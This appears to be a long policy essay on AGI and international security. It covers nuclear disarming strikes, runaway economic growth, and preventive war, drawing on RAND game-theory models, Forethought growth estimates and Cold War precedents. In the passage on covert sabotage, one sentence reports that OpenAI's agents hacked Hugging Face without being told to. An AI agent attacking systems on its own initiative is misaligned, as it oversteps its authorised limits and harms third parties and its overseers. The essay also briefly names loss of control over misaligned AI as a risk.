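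Military systems also have defences that a company's network lacks, such as air gaps, which physically separate a computer from any outside network. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that AGI would have no reliable way round an air gap. That is probably right, although air gaps can sometimes be crossed. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. But it took years to prepare and Iran's enrichment programme recovered, whereas a disarming attack would have to work everywhere at the same moment.

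Fearon suggests simple precautions, such as combining encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. He also notes that damage to communications is temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could undermine deterrence, considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack an early-warning system outright. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying the system.

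The war in Ukraine supports the same conclusion. Russia has strong reasons to use all its cyber weapons there, and Weisiger observes that they have not disabled Ukrainian society. But this evidence comes from human hackers using today's tools, and an AGI might be much better.

### From an idea to a fleet

A superintelligent designer would still need factories, materials, trained crews and an organisation willing to change how it works. Fearon gives the example of drone swarms. Even if AGI invented a brilliant way to use them, people would have to make thousands of small decisions about producing them and fitting them into an army, and many would disagree. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the volume, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely. On that schedule, a lead of a few months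 seems much less dangerous.

Rivals would use any time they had to develop countermeasures, as each side in Ukraine has answered the other's drones with jamming and with nets hung over roads. Weisiger argues that the most useful systems would also become the enemy's main targets, so a military that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing them, and its factory output would limit what AGI could achieve. He expects the largest gains to come against countries that are unprepared for modern war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a state with AGI could become far more dangerous to its neighbours without being able to disarm any nuclear rival. Fearon thinks that better sensors and more accurate weapons would, on balance, help defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory.

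Pimpale replies that the obstacles have always been expense rather than physics. He argues that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating engineering, paperwork and management. A country with a large AI lead could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors that a disarming strike would need. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also reduce the deaths from such a strike to tens of thousands, and so lessen the moral revulsion that has helped to restrain leaders.

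Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two space-launch companies he examines, research accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove at least two-thirds of production costs. Pimpale expects some savings there, because production includes engineers' time and expensive components made in small batches. But his hypothetical example of missile defence relies on a hundredfold saving, with the cost of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold drop would only make the two cost the same.

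He also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. A defender with last year's AI could probably cut its costs somewhat too, and nets and decoys are already cheap.

A state could not secretly put thousands of interceptors into orbit, so its rivals would have years to respond. But it could use AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, and Winter-Levy warns that its adversaries might not know anything had changed. He thinks the crucial question is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than other states adapt. If it does, there will be windows of vulnerability, even if they later close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that fear of such a window would itself push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert.

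### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for such a lead is the American nuclear monopoly, which did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads and railways into West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city going in the meantime.

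The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948, so it could not have been sure of winning a war with them. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

They were also unsure how long their lead would last. Ankit Panda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, recalls that American intelligence estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb differed widely. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, but analysts argued about whether they came from a bomb, and Truman seems to have remained doubtful long afterwards. A state relying on an AGI lead could misjudge its rivals just as badly.

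Advocates of the dominance argument can fairly answer that fifty bombs are a poor comparison for superintelligence. The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States a new way to destroy cities but no way to stop the Soviet army from occupying western Europe. AGI might offer both, along with other weapons that keep improving. The monopoly years, 1945 to 1949, are therefore better evidence about politics than about technology. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, roughly like a rival after a disarming strike, and it still did not do what the United States told it to. Weisiger draws a similar lesson from Afghanistan and Iraq, where overwhelming American force failed to produce the governments that Washington wanted. He doubts that even a reliable new nuclear monopoly would let a state win its everyday disputes.

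### Would superintelligence find a way round?

The hardest reply to assess is that people can't list what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues say that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give viruses before modern medicine as an example.

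That is a good reason to put the probability above zero, but not to choose any particular number. Intelligence also does not remove every limit. Fearon describes a general who chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AGI could know the result before he gave the order, because it would not have the information. A submarine captain could choose a route in the same way. An AGI might still find the submarine by other means, but it could not deduce where it was going.

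Fearon compares the unlimited version of the argument to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. Whatever defense a state finds, someone can suppose that AGI will overcome it, even by brainwashing the enemy's leaders. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could do that, but he adds that racing to build it first would then make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

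## Could one state use AGI to outgrow all the others?

A state with a large enough economy could outspend its rivals and win over their allies without disarming or attacking anyone or breaking a treaty. The most direct treatment of this route is *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change society. Forethought calls the paper's conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

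### Manufacturing workers

A country produces things with labour and capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. If it doubles its capital without adding workers, output grows by much less because nobody is free to run the extra machines. The formula economists usually use, with capital earning about 30 percent of national income, gives a rise of only 23 percent. Populations grow slowly, so rich countries rely mostly on better technology for growth.

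AGI combined with capable robots would remove that limit, because a country could build workers the way it builds machines. Doubling both workers and machines would double output, and the country could use the extra output to build still more robots, chips and factories.

Very fast growth would still require much more productive machines. An economy's growth rate is the share of output it reinvests times the yearly output per dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Forethought puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, roughly four years of world output, so a dollar of capital now produces about 25 cents a year. A country that reinvested 40 percent of its output and lost 7 percent of its capital each year would grow at 3 percent. To grow at 30 percent, it would need about 93 cents of yearly output from each dollar of capital. Running a factory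 168 hours a week instead of 40 would bring a gain of about that size, but chip plants and steelworks already run day and night.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, lists estimates that AI will raise output by a total of 1 to 45 percent, mostly over about ten years. It also lists a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, which estimated growth of 45 percent or more every year. Hanson assumed that machines could do every human task, while the other forecasters assumed they could do only some. If even a small but essential part of the work still needs people, it will slow the rest.

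### From a quarter of world output to nine-tenths

Suppose a state produces 25 percent of world output, about the American share today, and AGI raises its growth to 30 percent a year while everyone else grows at 3 percent. Its share *s* after *t* years is given by

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (1/3) × (1.30 / 1.03)ᵗ.

The state would pass half of world output in about 5 years, 77 percent in 10 and 90 percent in about 14. Aschenbrenner similarly suggests on his site, Situational Awareness, that growth in the tens of percent a year would put the leaders far ahead within a decade. Other countries' combined output would still grow by about 50 percent over the 14 years.

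With a smaller gap in growth rates, outgrowing the rest of the world takes generations. In a RAND model of the years 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If only the leader gained those points, it would need 30 years to pass half of world output and about 90 to reach nine-tenths. No large economy has ever grown at 30 percent a year for long. Even China's exceptional growth was about 10 percent a year over three decades.

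The leader also has to stay ahead. If the others adopted the same technology after two years and then also grew at 30 percent a year, the leader's share of world output would stop rising at 35 percent. It would need a lead of nearly five years to reach half.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Forethought's argument assumes that after AGI, larger economies grow faster because they can invest more in AI labour and research. It doesn't require the leader to have a permanently higher growth rate. In Forethought's formula, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years, where *k* sets the pace. If one of two isolated countries starts twice as large as the other, with initial growth of 4 percent against 2 percent, its economy is six times as large after 20 years. Five years later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so the formula can only describe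 a limited period.

However, if the United States had 25 percent of world output and the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would pull ahead. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc could start outgrowing the rest sooner than a single country could.

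Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, modelled a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. But using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. If hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

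*βρ* > *λ₁λ₂*.

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, *ρ* is how strongly better technology widens use, and *λ₁* and *λ₂* are the rates at which the two gaps would close if they did not affect each other. If both rates are 20 percent a year, *λ₁λ₂* is 0.04, so the lead grows if *β* and *ρ* are both even slightly above 0.2.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth the gap tended to close. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In the model, a lead in technology feeds on itself when one of the numbers is positive. Sytsma drew that number from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold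 gaps. In 82 runs, the leader got that far ahead without AI that speeds up its own improvement, though it usually took longer. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, and it leaves out alliances.

### What the leader would have to build or buy

An economy growing 30 percent a year would be 39 times as large after 14 years. The United States generates about a seventh of the world's electricity. If its economy grew that much and its electricity use kept pace, it would need more than five times as much electricity as the whole world generates today. More efficient machines would reduce the total, and much of the new output might be software and research, but robots and factories would still need power.

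Construction takes time too. Sytsma cites estimates of two and a half to six and a half years to build a chip plant, and up to five and a half for a data centre. New mines often take more than a decade to open. A leader with a five-year head start might finish only one generation of chip plants before the followers caught up, unless robots could build much faster.

The leader would also have to buy from countries that had reason to fear it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors, and it restricted exports during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output could survive a sudden end to trade. Even if that temporarily cut every country's output to a third, the leader would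 still be the largest economy, and it could threaten to stop trading to get better terms. But a leader with 25 percent of world output couldn't make that threat, so suppliers would have the most power over it early on.

Sytsma tested what happens if the follower tries to stop the leader once it is five times as rich. The strongest version of this policy restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. It prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps in runs where AI did not speed up AI research, but only 12 percent in runs where it did. Waiting to intervene is therefore much riskier if AI can speed up AI research.

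### Inventing is easier to see than adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power in great-power competition depends less on who invents a technology than on how well a country spreads it across many industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine production more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States got more out of computers.

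*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes two national strategies that fit this contrast. The United States is betting on the most advanced models and expects them to bring benefits soon, while China is spreading AI through manufacturing and consumer industries. If Ding is right, China could gain more from AGI than the country that invents it.

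New technologies usually take decades to spread. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), points out that factory owners at first used electricity as a simple substitute for central steam power. The larger gains came after they redesigned their factories around small motors. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary interviewed for the paper, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

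Slow adoption would hold back followers as well as the leader, so Forethought thinks the strongest objection to its argument is that followers could copy the leader. A follower can often learn from a finished product, or even from an announcement. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model performed better with more computing time per question, which made it much easier for others to build similar systems. It would also be hard to stop rivals from getting a few chips or robots and taking them apart, though the most advanced chips are difficult to manufacture even with a sample.

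The leader's own companies would also help its rivals catch up. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by working with them. For example, they could direct workers in German factories as they built new kinds of robot, but those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make Americans richer, and keep blocking them for years. Forethought thinks a determined government could do this, perhaps by widening today's controls on chip exports, but only with an unusually coordinated effort.

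A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets or be able to steal them. That would help protect the research, but the leading state would still have to keep foreigners from buying the products.

Even a large lead might fade if the leader reached the limits of technology and other states caught up. Forethought suggests that a state could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but a state with nine-tenths of world output might not feel bound by it.

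### The New '90s

In The New '90s, Pavel and colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States outgrows all other states. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of AGI instead of letting it spread. American companies build huge data centres, and their AI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it, and the American government decides who gets access.

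The scenario assumes that the United States relies far less on foreign suppliers than it does now, that its AI does what people intend, and that AGI does not weaken its government. The government also keeps tight control of AGI because widespread use is dangerous, yet the economic boom depends on widespread use. Washington could try to let American companies use AGI under supervision while denying it to everyone else, but leaks would become harder to prevent as more companies used it.

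The name also understates how much the order would change. In the 1990s the United States produced between a quarter and a third of world output, and other countries could still defy it. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 against American wishes, and within four years Washington had lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed in response. If the United States produced nine-tenths of world output and controlled the AI that other countries' hospitals and banks relied on, India would find it much harder to defy Washington.

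### Would AGI favour autocracies?

In Authoritarian Advantage, China gets ahead by using AGI throughout its economy. Robots take over low-skilled work, and AI identifies dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. The United States suffers from unemployment, disinformation and unrest, then raises trade barriers that slow its growth and strain its relations with allies that trade heavily with China. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI would fix some old weaknesses of autocracy.

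The first weakness is poor information. Subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Pavel and colleagues suggest that a loyal and truthful AI adviser could solve it. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AGI with satellite images could have spotted the lie. But when Mao Zedong's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the policy's failures in 1959, Mao dismissed him. A ruler who punishes honest ministers can also order engineers to retrain a truthful AI. Better surveillance may even worsen his information, because people who know the state is listening are careful about what they say.

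The claim about the cost of surveillance is more convincing. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI could read and listen to far more at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to let governments repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and wants the United States to stay ahead of them, but the reasoning holds up regardless. Surveillance helps a ruler keep power, but it doesn't necessarily make a country rich, as North Korea shows by being both closely watched and poor.

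Pavel and colleagues also recall the Cold War fear that central planning would outperform markets, and suggest that AGI might supply what Soviet planners lacked. Those planners kept adding machines while the workforce barely grew. AI workers would have solved that problem, but they would help a market economy in the same way. A planner with AGI could process far more data, but firms and households would have AGI too, and their decisions would become harder to predict. China's strength in manufacturing and robotics is a better reason to take the scenario seriously, and it would matter under any form of government.

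### Everyone else

Either outcome would leave most countries richer than they are now but much less powerful. If the leader had 90 percent of world output and the others spent 2.5 percent of theirs on defence, the leader could match all their defence budgets combined with about 0.3 percent of its own output. France and India could probably still refuse its most serious demands as long as their nuclear weapons worked. Brazil and Indonesia have no nuclear weapons, and the leader could pressure them just by threatening to cut off their access to AI.

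Some middle powers would have a better chance. The Netherlands, Japan and the Gulf states have machines, materials or energy that the leader needs, and they could demand guaranteed access to AGI in return. They would have to bargain early, before the leader learned to do without them. The American government has already started Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. The EU's members kept their independence through that decline, but it took 45 years and a friendly superpower protected them.

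Joining the winning bloc might not be safe for long. Forethought imagines a world of a hundred people with equal wealth. Fifty-one could join together and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold a bloc of democracies together, but its smaller members would have reason to worry about being left out next.

If AGI spreads widely, a country could do well from it without building the best models. CFR, the think tank that published Segal's essay, expects a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change to matter as much as its models, so a small, well-run country could gain more per person than the United States or China.

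Poor countries have the most to lose. South Korea, China and Vietnam all grew by moving cheap workers from farms into factories, and other countries could not do the same if robots became cheaper than any worker. In Authoritarian Advantage, China offers governments in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power. A president who needed that surveillance to stay in office would find it hard to refuse Beijing's demands.

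## Could fear of losing the race to AGI start a war?

AGI would bring military dominance or runaway growth only if it did roughly what its enthusiasts expect. But a government could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first just because it believed them. Such a war could wreck the international order even if nobody ever built AGI, or if AGI gave its owner no lasting advantage.

Fear of falling behind a rival is an old motive for war. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Political scientists call such a war preventive, meaning that the attacker fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive war, the attacker thinks the enemy is about to strike.

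### A promise that nobody can enforce

War is wasteful, so two sensible governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon explained in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* why they sometimes fail. One reason he gave is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's bargain.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either state, so both do better with an even split, which gives each of them 50.

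Now suppose the first state expects its chance of winning to fall to 20 percent because its rival is about to build AGI. Fighting later will be worth 20 − 15 = 5, so once the rival is stronger, it will need to offer the first state only a little more than 5. The rival can promise today to keep the even split, but it will have no reason to keep that promise later, and no court can enforce it. Fighting now is worth 35 to the first state and waiting is worth about 5, so it attacks, even though both states would have preferred the even split and neither has misjudged anything.

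If war would instead cause losses of 60, as a nuclear war might, fighting now is worth 50 − 60 = −10. Conceding everything is worth 0, so the declining state would rather give up the whole stake than fight. Leaders could still convince themselves to fight by placing a higher value on the stake. A government that thought a rival with AGI would destroy it might value the stake at 200, and fighting would then be worth 100 − 60 = 40.

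The declining state also doesn't have to be sure that its rival will succeed. Go back to a war that costs 15, and let *q* be the probability that the rival gains the advantage. If it doesn't, the even split continues. Waiting is then worth

50(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 50 − 45*q*,

which drops below 35 once *q* passes one-third. A government could think AGI would probably come to nothing and still attack.

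### Mushroom Cloud Computing

Pavel and colleagues imagine China as the declining state. Its leaders watch the American lead in AI grow and the American military reorganise, while China cannot buy the best chips. They fear economic strangulation and a loss of control at home, and they conclude that they will soon fall behind for good. They might respond by stepping up their efforts to control Taiwan, perhaps by threatening to take it by force. Despite its name, the scenario does not include the use of a nuclear weapon, and it ends with a conflict that "could spiral out of control".

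A war started out of fear of losing the race to AGI is plausible only if a country that controls the key points of the AI supply chain can hold its rivals back. If it can't, AGI will probably spread to many countries, and the war would have no purpose. The scenario is therefore most plausible if American chip controls work.

China would also have to estimate how much the United States expects to gain. Rendall and colleagues recall that a congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese planner who took these statements at face value would choose a high *q*. Aschenbrenner suggests that a victorious America could promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but this would not reassure the planner because the commitment problem makes such a promise worthless.

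In Cold War 2, another of the eight scenarios, the United States and China each try to keep chips and research from the other, but both end up with roughly equal AGI. The United States loses its old military and economic edge, which is why Pavel and colleagues count the outcome as a gain for its adversaries. Neither country faces a steep decline, so neither has much reason for preventive war. The danger is that both sides crowd the area around Taiwan and the South China Sea with autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines, and a malfunction could look like an attack. Parity is also reassuring only if both governments believe in it, and each would keep wondering whether the other was hiding a breakthrough.

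### From sabotage to missiles

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme has several options short of war. In rough order of severity, it could:

- spy on laboratories and steal their models
- corrupt data or code so that a training run quietly fails
- attack a data centre's power and cooling through its computers
- abduct or kill researchers
- cut off the supply of chips
- bomb the data centres

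Milder acts, such as sabotage, seem to carry a small expected loss. Suppose an act of sabotage sets a state back 2 units and has a one in ten chance of starting a war that would set it back another 60. The expected loss is 8 units. If the state's chance of winning a stake worth 100 units fell from 50 to 20 percent, its expected loss would be 30, so sabotage is worthwhile if it prevents that fall more than about 27 percent of the time. Nuclear weapons can therefore make open war unattractive and leave sabotage tempting. But repeated operations raise the overall risk, and after seven of them, the chance that at least one has led to war is just over half.

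The victim of an attack may not know whom to blame. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination could all stay covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. AI agents can also attack without being told to, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have trouble believing that it was an accident.

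China could hurt American AI companies without striking the United States by halting chip production in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy, so China would lose less from a halt than the United States would, and tighter controls would reduce its loss further. But a blockade would be a poor way to stop a nearly finished project, because the chips for it would already be in American data centres. China also couldn't count on capturing a working industry, since the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. The war would first harm Taiwan's 23 million people, who have very little say in the race.

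### Pearl Harbor, Iraq and Stuxnet

Pavel and colleagues support their scenario with three historical cases, of which Pearl Harbor is the closest in motive. In 1941 the United States cut off the oil that Japan's navy ran on, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 percent of the size of the American one to about 30 percent by 1944. But Japan could measure its decline, because it knew how much oil it had left and could count the ships that American yards were building. China cannot measure its position in AI this way. Japan also attacked the existing American fleet rather than the shipyards, to gain time to seize oil in Southeast Asia. The analogy therefore fits a Chinese move against Taiwan better than a strike on American data centres. Unlike Japan in 1941, China has nuclear weapons, and Pavel and colleagues think its close economic ties with the rest of the world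 might restrain it.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is better evidence that belief alone can be enough to start a war. The American government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme, but inspectors later found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. However, Iraq was weak, and American leaders expected an easy victory. North Korea, which had artillery in range of Seoul, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year, and the United States did not invade it.

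Iran did not go to war over the Stuxnet attack, which shows that a state can sabotage another's nuclear program without starting a war. But the sabotage only delayed Iran's nuclear program and did not remove the motive for a strike, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

All three cases involve a target without nuclear weapons. A Chinese-American race looks more like two cases that Pavel and colleagues leave out. Kennedy's administration discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in October 1964, and sounded out Moscow about it, but the United States did not attack. Soviet leaders considered a strike on China in 1969, when it had only a few nuclear weapons, and also decided against it. Those precedents are encouraging, but Washington and Moscow expected a nuclear China to be dangerous, whereas some people now tell their governments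 that a loss in the AGI race would be permanent.

### When racing makes sense

Game theorists study such choices by assigning each outcome a value and working out what each side would do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets a value of *A* and the second gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

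Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3, which makes the left side 16. One country can then expect the following:

| Choices | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is cautious | 66 | 51 |
| It is cautious, its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

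When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, though each would get 60 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 25, each country should do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival accelerates, the risk of catastrophe exists anyway, so holding back only loses ground. This is a coordination game, and the difficulty is trusting the rival to be cautious.

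Fear of coming second can turn the coordination game back into a dilemma. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, since the second country can still use AGI once it exists. But a government that expected to be subjugated if it lost might set *B* at −100. The left side of the formula would then be 40, so a catastrophe cost of 25 would no longer deter that government from racing.

In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Restraint lasts if caution earns enough in the meantime. With *c* at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, caution has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 6 more. So restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer, which is when it matters most. Countries can also agree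 that if one of them cheats, both will accelerate from then on, but that works only if they can detect cheating.

That model does not allow attacks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, starts with a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the fastest growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Only the last change, adding risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

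Repeated interaction can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes matters worse in Root's. Either is possible in theory, because a long relationship gives each side more chances to reward the other and more chances to retaliate. In both models, a shared danger makes cooperation possible, and the outcome depends on whether leaders see that danger as large. Neither study shows whether leaders in Beijing and Washington do.

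### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on which acts are more serious than others and by keeping data centres away from cities.

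A RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the idea useful but the threat not credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

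The last two objections seem to me the most serious.

Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack, which nobody can miss, but under MAIM it would have to respond to a research result inside a rival's computers. Rendall and colleagues note that spies can't count AI the way they once counted planes and missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. METR struggles to measure the strongest models even when their developers cooperate, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less.

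Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close to superintelligence. Its spies raise the alarm 80 percent of the time when the rival really is close, and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. If they raise the alarm, the probability goes up to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 percent.

Only about one alarm in six would be true. That is below the one-in-three chance at which fighting became worthwhile in the earlier example, so the government should wait. If it had initially put the chance at 20 percent, the same alarm would raise its estimate to 50 percent, and it would attack. Two governments with equally good spies could make opposite decisions because they started with different beliefs.

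The threat of sabotage also gives an ambitious state a reason to hide its work and finish quickly. It could spread its research over many sites and keep copies of its models in places its rivals don't know about. Those precautions would make MAIM less effective and the rivals more frightened.

### Why leaders might not fight

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: the United States might lose it, it might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. They are fairly cautious about the risk of war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to end the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

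But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, examines which conditions make a preventive attack more likely. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark points out that experts who convince politicians that AGI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but may also give them a reason to attack. Keeping politicians uninformed is hardly a solution, since they would then learn about AGI in the middle of a crisis.

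RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do may make the pressure to act especially strong, but may also deter leaders from taking a great risk to counter a vague and distant danger. The study also considers the danger of preventive war after one state has AGI, since that state might attack to stop others from catching up.

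A government can reduce its own temptation to attack by making it less disastrous to fall behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have roughly this aim in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Suppose such measures kept the declining state's chance of winning a war in the earlier example from falling below 40 percent. Fighting later would then be worth 25 instead of 5, and the state would have to be more than 60 percent sure of its rival's success before attacking made sense.

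### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI, when governments can only guess at one another's abilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker race, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress, would shorten that period. AGI could then help keep the peace by simulating crises, showing a president, for example, how Beijing would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to an ally's economy. If rivals used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

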